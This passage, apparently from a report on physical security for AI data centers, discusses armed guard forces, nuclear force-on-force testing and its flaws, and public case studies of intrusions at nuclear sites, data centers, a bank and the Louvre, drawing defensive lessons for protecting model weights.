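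A data center can confirm alarms by video, but this takes time. Suppose its staff need two minutes to assess the alarm and call the police, the dispatcher needs one minute, and the nearest patrol car is seven minutes away. The police then arrive after ten minutes, three minutes after the intruder in the worked example has finished. They might still catch a thief on the road, but they are too late to stop an intruder from planting a device.

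The Police1 commentary *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* warns that the agency responding to a data center may have only a handful of officers available. Sheriff Mike Chapman of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has many data centers, wants operators and public agencies to test their joint plans, including whether dispatchers can reach the right person at 2 a.m. and whether responders can get through the gates. Both can be tested without a mock battle, and fixing any problems found could save several minutes.

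### The threat that nuclear guards must defeat

How strong a guard force must be depends on the attacker it is meant to stop. For nuclear sites, the government defines that attacker in its design basis threat. US nuclear power plants must protect against sabotage that could release radiation. The two commercial sites with the most sensitive nuclear material, in Virginia and Tennessee, must also protect against its theft.

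The public version of the NRC's design basis threat describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die, carry automatic weapons and may have help from an insider. They may also use vehicle bombs or computer attacks. The number of attackers is secret. An AI company could write a similar document based on RAND's attacker classes, so that its guards can train against a specific opponent.

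The threat definition is partly a political decision, because each weapon attackers are assumed to have costs nuclear plants money. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 2006 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had removed some weapons from a staff proposal after the industry objected, which created the appearance of industry influence. The NRC said its decisions reflected what a private force could reasonably be expected to defend against.

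NRC rules exempt nuclear plants from protecting against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", including foreign governments, because national defense is the government's job. SL5, however, is meant to protect against these attackers. Most of their operations would probably be covert, so SL5 doesn't directly conflict with the NRC exemption, but copying a nuclear plant's guard force would not by itself prepare a data center for a military raid.

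### How mock attacks work, and the latest results

Regulators test guards at nuclear sites with mock attacks called force-on-force exercises. The NRC has run them at power plants since 1991 and visits each plant every three years. Under the program in place in 2025, inspectors spent the first week touring the plant, studying its defenses and playing out attacks on a model. They and advisers from US Special Operations Command designed scenarios to exploit possible weaknesses.

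About two weeks later, a mock attack team tried to reach safety equipment and simulate destroying it. Both sides used laser equipment and blanks instead of bullets. A second set of guards provided the plant's actual security during the exercise.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results for 2025, from 17 inspections at power plants and one at a nuclear fuel site:

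| Outcome | What it means | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out their defense plan successfully | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of a target set, but not all of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards failed to carry out an effective defense | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something unusual distorted the result too much to judge it | 0 |

The NRC canceled three more exercises, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in government funding. Of the 33 that took place, 6% were ineffective. If the exercises were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.7% to 20%. Exercises at the same site share guards and plans, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

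A target set is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or drain the cooling water from its spent fuel. According to the NRC staff's background paper on the program, an exercise is ineffective when the attackers destroy or disable the whole set. Attackers who blow up one of two backup pumps may achieve only a marginal result, because the other can still cool the reactor.

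That count makes sense for a reactor with redundant equipment, and it could also suit sabotage of a data center with spare cooling. It is too generous for theft or implantation, because a thief succeeds by getting away with one readable copy of the weights, and a spy may need only one altered server. An AI operator should count an exercise as a failure if a tester reaches a protected machine with enough time to work on it.

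From 2018 to 2025, the NRC counted eight ineffective exercises, between zero and two each year. All eight led to "Green" findings, the lowest rating for security significance. The NRC keeps the details secret to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't judge whether that rating was justified.

In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026), who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, puts the failure rate at 5% to 10% of plants a year. His range is plausible as an average: at 18 inspections a year, eight failures at different sites over eight years would be about 5.6% of inspections. But two of those years had no ineffective exercises.

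The older results were much worse. By 1998, according to Lyman, mock attackers had achieved their aim at 27 of the 57 plants tested (47%), even though the owners had strengthened their defenses beforehand. The later improvement is good evidence that the combination of repeated testing and stronger defenses worked, but the exercises also changed, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

### Whether the exercises flatter the defenders

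Guards who know when a mock attack is coming can rest, rehearse and check their equipment. In 2003, GAO found that nuclear plants had added guards or barriers for the exercises, while the mock attackers lacked training in terrorist tactics and sometimes carried unrealistic weapons. GAO recommended that the attackers be trained and able to use all the capabilities described in the design basis threat. The NRC adopted the recommendation, but plants still receive advance notice.

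The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* defends advance notice on safety and logistical grounds, because people with blank-firing weapons run through a working nuclear plant and the operator has to staff two guard forces. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* adds that staffing both forces must not push overtime to unacceptable levels.

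These are good reasons for announcing a full mock battle, but an operator can still run smaller surprise tests of whether guards answer the radio or how soon they reach a door. It can also announce the week of an exercise but choose the shift at random, which makes it harder to put only the best guards on duty.

Other features can favor the plant. In the two weeks between visits, which the NRC will extend to three in 2027, the plant may challenge parts of a scenario as unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. The industry also manages the mock attack teams, one through its lobbying group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, and another through the plant owners Entergy and NextEra. The NRC answers that its inspectors and the military advisers supervise the attackers, who must be separate from the plant's guards.

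The NRC is giving nuclear plants a much larger role in force-on-force exercises. American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted in April to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, going further than the staff had recommended. In *Staff Requirements*, the memo recording the decision, Safford (2026) tells the staff to move to observing a single exercise that the plant conducts.

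NRC-led exercises guard against conflicts of interest by using an independent attack team, standardized laser equipment and scenarios that the agency develops. According to the NRC staff's background paper, exercises that the agency only observes have none of these protections. The staff also write that mock attacks still reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot see in written plans. The staff must describe the transition by June 2028 and could add new safeguards then.

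Lyman sees the change as a return to an industry proposal that the September 11 attacks stopped, and argues that it gives plants too many chances to arrange a win. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) replies that the wider overhaul preserves inspection goals at about half the previous cost. It adds that the agency will keep its power to review and approve scenarios as plants take a larger part in writing them. Safford's memo also directs staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines significantly.

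An AI company that tests its own guards has the same conflict of interest, and no regulator oversees the tests. It can reduce the problem by hiring outsiders to play the attackers, letting them design the scenarios, and having them report to the board or an outside assessor as well as to the head of security.

### Leaked plans, sleeping guards and false records

Guards have also cheated on tests. In January 2004, the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that two members of the protective force at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee had seen computer simulations of the attack scenarios shortly before a June 2003 exercise, which made its results unreliable. Current and former guards described similar practices going back to the 1980s, such as learning in advance which building and wall the attackers would target.

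In 2012, before guards at Y-12 took a security knowledge exam, an inspector found a copy of it in a guard's patrol vehicle. The contractor had received the exam for review, and a manager had passed it on. People with an interest in good results had access to the test. An operator can avoid this by giving test scenarios only to the few people who need them for safety, none of whom should be responsible for the guards' performance.

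In March 2007, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a warning that guards were sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It passed the warning to the plant's owner, Exelon, which did not confirm it. A guard then filmed colleagues asleep in the room where they were stationed to respond to any attack. Exelon ended its contract with the guard company, Wackenhut, and hired its own force. The NRC proposed a $65,000 fine in 2009.

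The first investigation failed partly because the company was checking its own contractor, so guards need a way to report problems to someone outside their chain of command. Guards also get bored waiting for an attack that almost never comes, and short rotations and unannounced radio checks keep them awake better than a rule against sleeping does by itself.

Written patrol records are weak evidence that patrols took place. At the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, a fire protection specialist recorded hourly fire patrols for more than five years, including some he had not carried out. Security guards can falsify patrol records in the same way. Electronic checkpoints show only that a guard's device reached each place. Comparing a sample of rounds with camera footage can show whether the guard was also there and awake.

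A site can meet its staffing target by having guards work longer hours and train less, but this leaves them more tired and less prepared. In 2005, the Energy Department's inspector general found that guards at Oak Ridge routinely worked more than 60 hours a week and spent about 40% less time on combat refresher training than their approved plan required.

The NRC limits guards at nuclear plants to 16 work hours in any 24-hour period and 72 in any seven-day period, and requires minimum time off. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026), a proposed rule would relax work-hour limits during sequestration, when a plant keeps essential staff on site in an emergency. It would also end annual fatigue reports. Emergencies may justify some flexibility, but guard fatigue is most dangerous when the threat is high.

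### Why the cheapest bid can be expensive

Guard companies usually charge by the hour, and wages are their largest cost. If buyers choose mainly on price, a bidder can win by paying guards less, training them less or keeping fewer spare staff to cover absences. A contract that penalizes empty posts but doesn't measure performance gives the company a reason to fill them with exhausted guards.

A cheaper guard contract saves an AI data center relatively little. A bid that is $3 an hour lower saves about $26,000 a year for each post staffed around the clock, or about $260,000 for ten posts. That is roughly the cost of four idle hours in the hall of 32,000 accelerators from the earlier example.

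Low pay also increases turnover, so more people learn the patrol times, alarm procedures and blind spots. A force of 40 that replaces half its guards each year will have employed 140 people after five years, counting the original 40. If one in 1,000 guards is compromised, the chance of having employed at least one rises from 3.9% with the original 40 to about 13% with all 140. New guards are also less likely to notice when something is out of place.

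Evidence from US federal buildings shows how hard it is for a client to supervise contract guards. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 62% of the 663 guards whose records it checked had at least one expired certification. In 27 covert tests GAO reported in 2024, guards missed a prohibited item, such as a baton or pepper spray, about half the time. The tests were too few to give a precise rate, and the guards were screening the public at busy entrances rather than a small technical staff, but the results show that having a guard contract in place does not ensure effective searches.

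An operator that employs its own guards can pay them more and keep them longer, but it may also overlook failures that would embarrass it, so in-house guards are not necessarily better. An operator that prefers a contractor can set minimum wages and training hours in the contract, tie payment to performance in surprise tests, and require the contractor to get the operator's approval before replacing guards.

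### Guards at AI data centers in 2025 and 2026

Google and Microsoft mention guard patrols but give few details about the guards. RAND recommends armed guards at SL5, but this does not show that any AI site has them.

The clearest recent reports of armed protection in the AI industry concern executives. *Efectele dezvoltării IA. Șefii marilor companii din domeniu călătoresc cu gărzi*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis by the Romanian news service Mediafax, describes companies hiring armed guards as hostility to AI grows and mentions an attempt to set fire to the home of OpenAI's chief executive. Protecting a traveling executive differs from defending a building, so these reports provide little information about the guards at data centers.

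Some future AI data centers may be built near an existing protective force. In July 2025, the Department of Energy chose four sites for private AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky, and Savannah River in South Carolina. Whether the sites' guards would protect a private data center depends on the lease and any agreement to pay for the service.

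The law makes full coverage by Department of Energy guards doubtful. The Atomic Energy Act lets the department arm contractors who protect property under US jurisdiction at facilities that the government owns or has under contract. A company's servers on leased land may not qualify. Even if they did, the deadly force regulation would allow such force mainly to defend life and nuclear assets. If the department designates the land, federal trespass rules could apply and would give guards grounds to remove or arrest an intruder.

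Distance is another problem. Savannah River covers about 310 square miles. If it were a circle with the guards at the center, they would have to drive almost ten miles to reach the edge, which would take about ten minutes at 60 miles an hour. That is twice the limit for open storage, before adding time to assess the alarm. The data center would need its own guard post, or would have to delay an intruder until the site's force arrived.

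### For and against armed private guards

The main argument for armed guards is that unarmed ones cannot stop an armed team. In the worked example, the site has a 0.90 chance of interrupting the intruder, but if the guards can only watch, their chance of defeating armed attackers is close to zero, and so is the system's effectiveness. Police may have the weapons to stop the attackers, but they would probably arrive too late. Visible armed guards might also deter some criminals.

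The cost is manageable for a large site. Keeping four armed guards on duty around the clock takes about 20 employees. At the earlier assumption of $200,000 per employee, this costs $4 million a year, or 0.4% of the $1 billion price of the hall's accelerators. Keeping ten on duty, the minimum for a large nuclear plant, would cost $10 million a year.

The first objection is that other threats are more likely than armed attack. Armed force is no use against a hacker or a bribed technician with a valid badge. An intruder who wants to plant a device needs to stay undetected, so an unarmed guard who sees the person and raises the alarm may ruin the operation. At many sites, the first few million dollars would buy more protection if spent on better sensors, stronger cages and a second technician for repairs.

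Arming guards also creates risks. A guard may shoot a lost contractor or a protester, and an insider on the force would be armed. NRC inspectors have advised plants on how to move guards and identify targets to avoid friendly fire, even though those guards train far more than most private guards. A poorly trained armed force could therefore endanger staff without doing much to stop a capable attacker.

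Nuclear regulation is moving toward more flexibility on guard forces. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed broad changes to its security rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* objects that reactor owners could dismiss their armed responders and rely on local police. NRC chairman Ho Nieh says in the agency's announcement that the old rules reflect past threats and the new ones focus on credible risks. An AI operator considering relying on local police would first have to measure how long they take to arrive with enough officers, and then build barriers that delay intruders for at least that long after the first reliable sensor detects them.

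Armed guards are most justified at a site that claims SL5, because it must expect attackers with the money and training for a violent break-in. Before relying on armed guards, the site should have strict rules on the use of force and hold regular mock attacks. Below that level, an operator can compromise by hiring off-duty police officers for a few posts, where the local department allows it. These officers usually keep their powers of arrest and know how to summon help, but their department may call them away in a wider emergency.

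## Documented intrusions into high-security sites

Mock attacks show how guards perform when they expect a test. Real intrusions are rarer, but the inquiries that follow can reconstruct what the fences, sensors, cameras and guards did. None of the well-documented cases involves an AI data center. The closest comparisons are nuclear sites, which have armed protective forces, and ordinary commercial data centers, where much less is at stake.

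### Y-12, Tennessee, 2012

The Y-12 National Security Complex processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons and planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the site's highly enriched uranium. They defaced the outer wall and hit it with a hammer but did not get inside. The fullest public account is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

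The perimeter sensors worked, and guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but nobody went promptly to look. A fixed camera covering the spot had been out of service for about six months, so an officer inside the building used a movable camera, which site policy did not allow for judging alarms. The protesters appeared on it while they were breaking in, but he did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the viewing port. Officers who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance because workers often turned up at night without warning, even though the plant had a procedure for approving such work.

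The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle to take a phone call and noticed the protesters only when they walked up and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon or stop them from taking things out of their backpacks. A supervisor then took control. The inspector general gives no response time in minutes, but the protesters had cut all three fences before guards first saw them.

Detection at Y-12 therefore failed at its last step, when a person has to recognize the alarm as real. An assessment two months earlier had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system.

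Maintenance at Y-12 had also deteriorated. Staff checked whether each device sent a signal, but not whether all of its features worked. One feature had been broken for an unknown length of time. If it had worked, it would probably have exposed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone. The Department of Energy required repairs to critical equipment to start within 24 hours, but Y-12 did not class its cameras as critical. It sent officers to check places where equipment had failed. A senior security official thought that overusing these checks, together with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent.

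Different contractors ran the sensors and the guards. Federal officials praised the site's security in reports that relied on the contractors' own assessments. Under pressure to cut costs, the guard contractor had stopped its nightly interior patrols. The government had also left the building without a type of delay barrier that protected other parts of the site. Officials disagreed about whether the reason was money or confidence in the building's strength.

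Within a day of the break-in, Y-12 reclassified the cameras as critical and started repairs, but one repaired camera failed again within days. The site also began adding barriers, and the government put the guards under the contractor that ran the sensors. Upgrading the equipment took longer. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the US watchdog group POGO, says the inspector general later examined security upgrades that had cost more than $50 million and reported that the systems needed extensive reengineering.

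### Pelindaba, South Africa, 2007

On the night of November 7 to 8, 2007, two armed groups broke into Pelindaba, a site west of Pretoria that had been the center of South Africa's secret nuclear weapons program and still held weapons-usable uranium. The groups entered through different sections of the fence, according to an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity (2015), a US news organization.

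Necsa, the state company that runs the Pelindaba site, said at the time that one group had switched off several layers of security, including an electric fence, which suggested knowledge of the system. Cameras recorded the men, but no guard was watching the footage. No one detected the intruders until they reached the emergency control room and found people there. A fireman fought them while a substitute watch officer called for help. *Armed robbery at Pelindaba* (World Nuclear News, 2007) reported that the intruders shot Anton Gerber, an operations officer in the emergency services, who survived.

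The other group exchanged fire with a security patrol, according to the Sowetan (2008), a South African newspaper. Both groups escaped, taking only a victim's phone, which they soon threw away. No official account gives a response time that an outsider could compare with their progress, but the watch officer called only after the intruders were inside a building.

Necsa suspended several security staff, including the manager, and the nuclear regulator said the evidence pointed to negligence by some of them. Experts sent by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas had been in danger, according to UN News' *No evidence of risk at trespassed South Africa nuclear plant* (2008). They recommended better training and equipment. The operator had begun a security upgrade in 2006, a year before the raid, but had not finished it. The IAEA called the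 upgrade plan an appropriate basis for protecting the site.

Who sent the intruders is still disputed, and the public evidence does not settle it. The South African government has described them as inept burglars looking for computers or civilian technology. Many US officials took the raid more seriously, and their view was closer to that of an unreleased independent investigation commissioned by Necsa's chief. Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables*, based on leaked intelligence documents, reports an allegation that China was behind the raid. Site designers still have to plan for the most dangerous explanation, because two coordinated armed groups got through the fence.

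Pelindaba still had ordinary security lapses after the improvements. In 2014, a reporter visited twice within a few days and found the entrance scanners out of order, and both times a guard waved the reporter through a vehicle entrance, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

### Doel, Belgium, 2014

The saboteur at the Doel nuclear plant probably entered with a valid badge. On August 5, 2014, someone opened a valve by hand and drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine of the Doel 4 reactor. The valve was meant to empty the oil quickly into a reserve tank during a fire. About 65,000 liters drained in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*.

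Nothing was detected until the plant shut down automatically. The shutdown protected the reactor, but the turbine still ran out of oil and seized. An alarm on the valve could have alerted operators while much of the oil remained. Guards at the gate could not have helped, because the person had a legitimate reason to be in the area.

Investigators looking into sabotage at a nuclear plant found no camera near the valve and a badge system that "left a lot to be desired", according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. Other signs of tampering included pumps that someone had shut down and glue in locks. A witness described a man in dark clothing with glasses or goggles, and police published a composite portrait more than five years later. Investigators concluded that an employee or subcontractor was responsible, but the investigation closed after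 seven years without identifying the culprit.

The reactor restarted on December 19, 136 days after the shutdown. VRT NWS gave an early repair estimate of €30 million, while The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor* put repairs at more than €100 million. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported a combined cost of nearly €140 million for the repairs and the outage. The later figures are probably more accurate, since nobody could know the full damage in the first weeks.

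After the sabotage at Doel 4, the plant required at least two people in strategic areas. *Doel 4*, by the plant's operator, Electrabel, also lists many more cameras, extra locks on major equipment, stricter access controls and areas that staff may no longer enter. A two-person rule might not have stopped a saboteur with an inattentive partner, but it would have given investigators a witness and a short list of suspects.

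The sabotage took place in a non-nuclear part of the plant. An AI data center has similar equipment in its cooling plant, where someone not allowed into the data hall could still stop its work. Cameras and valve alarms in the plant rooms therefore matter to an operator worried about sabotage, even though no model weights are there.

### Break-ins at commercial data centers

On October 2, 2007, masked robbers cut through a reinforced wall with a power saw at a Chicago colocation site run by the hosting company C I Host. They attacked the night manager with a stun gun and a blunt object and took at least 20 servers, according to a company letter quoted by Data Center Knowledge. *Masked thieves storm into Chicago colocation (again!)* (Goodin, 2007) reported that it was at least the fourth forced intrusion at the site in two years.

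The manager was working alone. IT Business' *Data centre robbery a warning of what lies ahead* says the robbers held him for two hours while they collected equipment. The wall delayed them somewhat, but the delay did little good because no help was on the way. An operator can reduce this danger by having a remote control room call a lone worker every 15 minutes and send help if the worker doesn't answer.

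Accounts of the loss differ. Data Center Knowledge, citing police, puts the total at $15,000, but Goodin attributes a $15,000 loss to one customer. Miner (2007), in the *Chicago Reader*, described about 20 high-end servers worth tens of thousands of dollars. A $15,000 total would value 20 servers at only $750 each, so Miner's figure is more believable. The data on the drives may have been worth more to the customers than the machines were.

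C I Host's lawyer said that the thieves probably knew the building, the company's operations and the technology (Miller, 2007, *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion*). That knowledge could have come from an insider or from experience gained in the three earlier break-ins. The company offered to replace customers' servers, and its chief executive said he no longer considered data centers as secure as IT managers believe. Neither the offer nor his remark described a stronger wall or a faster response. A tenant in such a building should ask for the history of break-ins and for proof that the landlord repaired the weakness each time.

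Leaving a site unstaffed removes the risk of hostages, but it also means nobody is there to notice an intrusion. In February 2011, thieves rammed a van into an unstaffed Vodafone exchange in Basingstoke, England, and stole network equipment. Although they wanted the hardware, the theft had the same effect as sabotage. IEEE Spectrum reported that customers across a wide area lost voice, text and mobile internet service.

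### Thieves posing as police or staff

In December 2007, thieves in police uniforms got into a data center near King's Cross station in London, reportedly by saying they were checking reports of people on the roof. They tied up the staff and stole equipment. Several US investment banks were customers of the site, and accounts conflicted on whether the robbery affected their services, according to Data Center Knowledge's *'Ocean's 11' Data Center Robbery in London* (2007).

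A uniform is weak evidence of identity, but guards have good reasons to admit real police quickly. Guards can address both concerns by keeping the visitors outside or in a mantrap while one guard calls the police on a number the site already has, which takes a minute or two. The site can agree in advance with the local force on a faster procedure for real emergencies.

Intruders can also pass as routine visitors by using false or stolen credentials. On October 20, 2006, thieves took equipment from the main London data center of the internet company Easynet. Nobody challenged them because they apparently had valid swipe cards, and the badge system may have recorded them as normal visitors. A biometric check might have stopped them at the door, and a guard who required a release order for outgoing equipment could have stopped them on the way out. Two weeks after the Easynet theft, thieves stole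 several router cards from a facility owned by the network company Level 3, which interrupted service for several customers.

The Energy Department's inspector general reported in 2005 that 16 foreign construction workers had used false documents to enter the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant on multiple occasions. There was no report of theft or sabotage. Guards can't tell whether a document is genuine by comparing its photo with the holder's face, so the operator has to verify it with the issuer before the holder's first visit.

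### Sumitomo, London, 2004

Security writers often cite the attempted theft from the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui as a case of fake cleaners planting keyloggers, which record what people type. The story comes from early press reports. Accountancy Age's *Bank attack used key-loggers costing just £20* quoted unnamed sources who said that cleaners, or people posing as cleaners, had attached small devices to the bank's computers. iTnews' *How to clean up after Sumitomo Mitsui* noted that officials had denied it.

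Accounts from the trial and the lead investigator differ from this version. *How police busted UK's biggest cybercrime case* (The Register, 2009) reports that Kevin O'Donoghue, a security supervisor at the bank, let in two hackers, who installed commercial keylogging software. *The big heist that came so close*, a BBC report by Ando, says they came through reception, where one of them asked for O'Donoghue, and installed the program from a USB stick. Ando dates the first visit to September 16, 2006, but the other accounts put the crime in 2004. The earlier year is probably right, because Ando also gives the date "Friday 1 October", which fits 2004 and not 2006.

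The bank had a staffed reception, cameras, antivirus software and a firewall. O'Donoghue's position allowed him to get the hackers past reception. He also reduced the sensitivity of the motion-triggered cameras so that most did not record, but he forgot two or three, as Detective Inspector Marc Kirby explains in iTnews' *Foiling a thoroughly modern bank heist*. The keylogger evaded the antivirus software. It stored its data on the computers and sent none out of the building, so there was no outgoing traffic for the firewall to block.

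Some employees noticed the strangers. O'Donoghue told them the men were there for a card game, which apparently satisfied them. Others wondered why he was asking about extra access badges. If employees had been able to report a security supervisor to someone outside his department, that person might have connected these suspicions.

The hackers returned about two weeks after the first visit, collected passwords and tried to send £229 million abroad. The transfers failed because the hackers had filled in a field incorrectly. The bank credited its systems and controls with preventing the theft, while the investigators gave more weight to the mistake. Before leaving, the hackers cut network cables and damaged computers to delay discovery. Staff noticed the damage when they returned to work, and the bank called the police.

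Nothing detected the keylogger while it was recording keystrokes. If the hackers had only wanted information, they would not have needed to attempt a transfer or cut a cable, and the keylogger might have stayed in place much longer. Weekly hardware inspections would not have found it either, since it was a program on an ordinary disk. Disabling the USB ports and checking the software on each machine against an approved list would have been more useful.

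O'Donoghue had no known criminal record, so he would probably have passed a commercial background check. The gang recruited him after people heard him boasting in pubs about his job. He was sentenced to four years and four months in prison. The bank later linked its door and computer access systems and required one-time passwords and fingerprint checks to log on. These measures make a stolen password much less useful, but they would not stop a security supervisor from bringing in a guest. Preventing that requires a rule that nobody may both admit a visitor and control the cameras that monitor the visit.

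In April 2013, a man posing as an IT engineer attached a device to a computer at a Barclays branch in London, and his gang stole about £1.3 million. That September, another fake engineer spent an hour in a different bank's branch, but police were already watching and he left without fitting his device. The Independent's *Foiled* reported 12 arrests and no staff involvement. Advance intelligence stopped the September plot, and a data center operator can get such intelligence only by cooperating with the police and security services.

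### RAF Brize Norton, England, 2025

On June 20, 2025, activists from Palestine Action entered RAF Brize Norton, Britain's largest air force base, and rode electric scooters to two refueling aircraft. They sprayed red paint into the engines and left without anyone stopping them. The group then published a video. Prosecutors later estimated the damage at about £7 million and charged several people.

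The base had a fence and guards, but the Ministry of Defence has not disclosed which sensors reacted or when guards learned of the intrusion. The public facts therefore show only that any response came too late. The defense secretary ordered a review of security at military bases.

An airfield has a perimeter several miles long, and large aircraft often stand in the open. A data center can keep its most valuable equipment behind several walls, so getting past the fence gives an intruder less access. But its transformers and cooling equipment may be outdoors, as exposed as the aircraft were.

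### The Louvre, Paris, 2025

The theft from the Louvre on October 19, 2025, is the best-documented recent case. Thieves used a truck-mounted lift to reach a balcony, broke through a glass door into the Apollo Gallery and took crown jewels valued at €88 million. Inspectors from the culture ministry investigated and later testified to parliament under oath. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records the hearing.

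Only one of two outdoor cameras near the entry point was working. It was an old analog model, but its pictures clearly show the thieves preparing and raising the lift. The control room had too few screens, and nobody opened that camera's feed until 9:38, when it was too late. Had staff watched it earlier, they would have been warned before the thieves touched the building.

The door alarm sounded within two seconds, and the display case alarms sounded instantly. Staff treated the alarms as real and moved visitors to safety, as their instructions required. The glass held for only seconds. A 2018 audit by the jeweler Van Cleef & Arpels had recommended strengthening both the display cases and the glass. The museum improved the cases but did much less about the glass, because different departments were responsible for the gallery and the palace building.

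A control room employee called the police at 9:35:33 but did not say exactly where the thieves had entered. The police assumed it was the glass pyramid at the main entrance and went there, passing the escaping thieves. Museum staff then sent the officers back toward the river. Private guards and a museum response team reached the thieves' equipment in time to save evidence, including DNA traces that helped police find suspects.

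The inspectors said the thieves got away with about 30 seconds to spare. Checking the camera earlier, using stronger glass or giving a precise location in the call to police could each have made up that time. But police arrival times normally vary by much more than 30 seconds, so none of these changes would have guaranteed an arrest.

The French Ministry of Culture concluded that the Louvre had underestimated the risk of theft and intrusion for more than 20 years. The museum's risk register scored intrusion at 8 out of 64, down from 12 a year earlier. Only 3% of the staff in the visitor and surveillance department had training on theft and intrusion in 2024. Several audits had warned the museum, but neither of the two senior administrators whom inspectors interviewed shortly after the theft knew of the two most important ones. Another report, from the Paris police, reached management on August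 29, seven weeks before the theft, according to the parliamentary question *Situation du musée du Louvre à Paris* (Grégoire, 2026).

The museum had begun planning new security equipment in 2017 and expected to finish in 2033. It spent roughly €90 million on security between 2016 and 2025, but only about €3 million of that went through this plan. Guy Amsellem, one of the inspectors, said that a long-term plan should not have halted urgent repairs. An AI company waiting for a purpose-built SL5 site could make the same mistake by delaying urgent repairs to its current buildings.

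The Louvre has since fitted a grille at the window, and it has a new president. The inspectors recommended special training and joint exercises with the police. A wider inquiry, *La protection du patrimoine national et la sécurisation des musées* (Portier and Corbière, 2026), found that only 54% of the 616 French museums that answered a survey had video surveillance. Portier and Corbière insist that museums must not turn into safes, because they exist to show people what they own. A data hall doesn't have this conflict because it can keep the public out entirely.

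### How the failures compare

| Case | Outsider or insider | First layer that failed | Did an alarm work? | Did people believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, 2012 | Outsiders | Checking of the fence alarms | Yes | No, guards missed or dismissed the signs |
| Pelindaba, 2007 | Outsiders, perhaps with inside knowledge | Electric fence and camera monitoring | Not at the fence; staff raised the alarm | Yes, once staff called for help |
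| Doel, 2014 | Insider | No alarm or camera at the valve | Only the automatic shutdown | Yes, but the turbine was already damaged |
| Chicago, 2007 | Outsiders who probably knew the site | Wall | Unclear | Robbers held the manager for two hours |
| King's Cross, 2007 | Outsiders dressed as police | Identity check at the entrance | Unclear | Staff believed the impostors |
| Easynet, 2006 | Unknown, with apparently valid cards | Badge check | Unclear | Nobody challenged the thieves |
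| Sumitomo, 2004 | Insider and two outsiders | Visitor control | No, the insider had turned down most cameras | Staff accepted an excuse |
| Brize Norton, 2025 | Outsiders | Perimeter | Not public | Not public |
| Louvre, 2025 | Outsiders | Monitoring of the outdoor camera | Yes, within two seconds | Yes, but police did not get the location |

The alarms worked at Y-12 and at the door of the Louvre, so better sensors would have made little difference. At Y-12, someone needed to look promptly at the right spot. At the Louvre, the intruders needed to be delayed longer, and the message needed to be more precise. At Doel and Sumitomo, insiders used access that their jobs gave them, so a stronger fence would have been irrelevant. The presence of a second person with no loyalty to the insider might have helped.

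The operators of several sites also knew about the weakness beforehand, from audits at the Louvre, daily reports of broken equipment at Y-12 and earlier break-ins at C I Host. For an AI data center, the time taken to repair a known security fault may therefore be as useful a measure as the number of faults inspectors find. The operator can calculate repair times from its own records without staging an attack.

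Another common problem was that security layers that were independent on paper relied on the same person or resource. O'Donoghue could influence both the reception and the cameras. Staff in the Louvre's control room had to watch the outdoor cameras, interpret the alarm and direct the police, with too few screens for a crisis.

### The cases that never become public

These cases can't show how often security fails, because the public hears about spectacular successes but rarely about an intruder who gave up at the fence. Suppose guards stop 90 of 100 attempts. If newspapers report eight of the ten successful attempts and only two of the 90 failed ones, the success rate among reported attempts is 80%, although the true rate is 10%.

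Secrecy causes the public record to undercount intrusions. A spy who copies a drive or plants a device wants nobody to find out, so the most successful operations are the least likely to appear in an inquiry. A site may also keep a discovered intrusion secret to protect an investigation or its reputation.

Break-ins by protesters are a poor guide to what spies could do. The Y-12 group made noise, waited for the guards and surrendered, and the Brize Norton group published its own video. Spies would have more money and training, and might spend months recruiting an employee. However, some targets are easier for protesters because they can accept arrest and do not have to escape. When protesters get through a fence, that is good evidence that the fence failed, but it does not establish that a spy could have reached the uranium or left with secret information.

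There is no publicly known case of someone stealing a frontier model's weights by physically entering a site, and no well-documented public case from 2025 or 2026 of intruders reaching the servers in an AI data center. The known losses happened without a break-in. The weights of Meta's early LLaMA model spread online in 2023 after the company shared them with researchers. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and software. He had copied them using his normal access.

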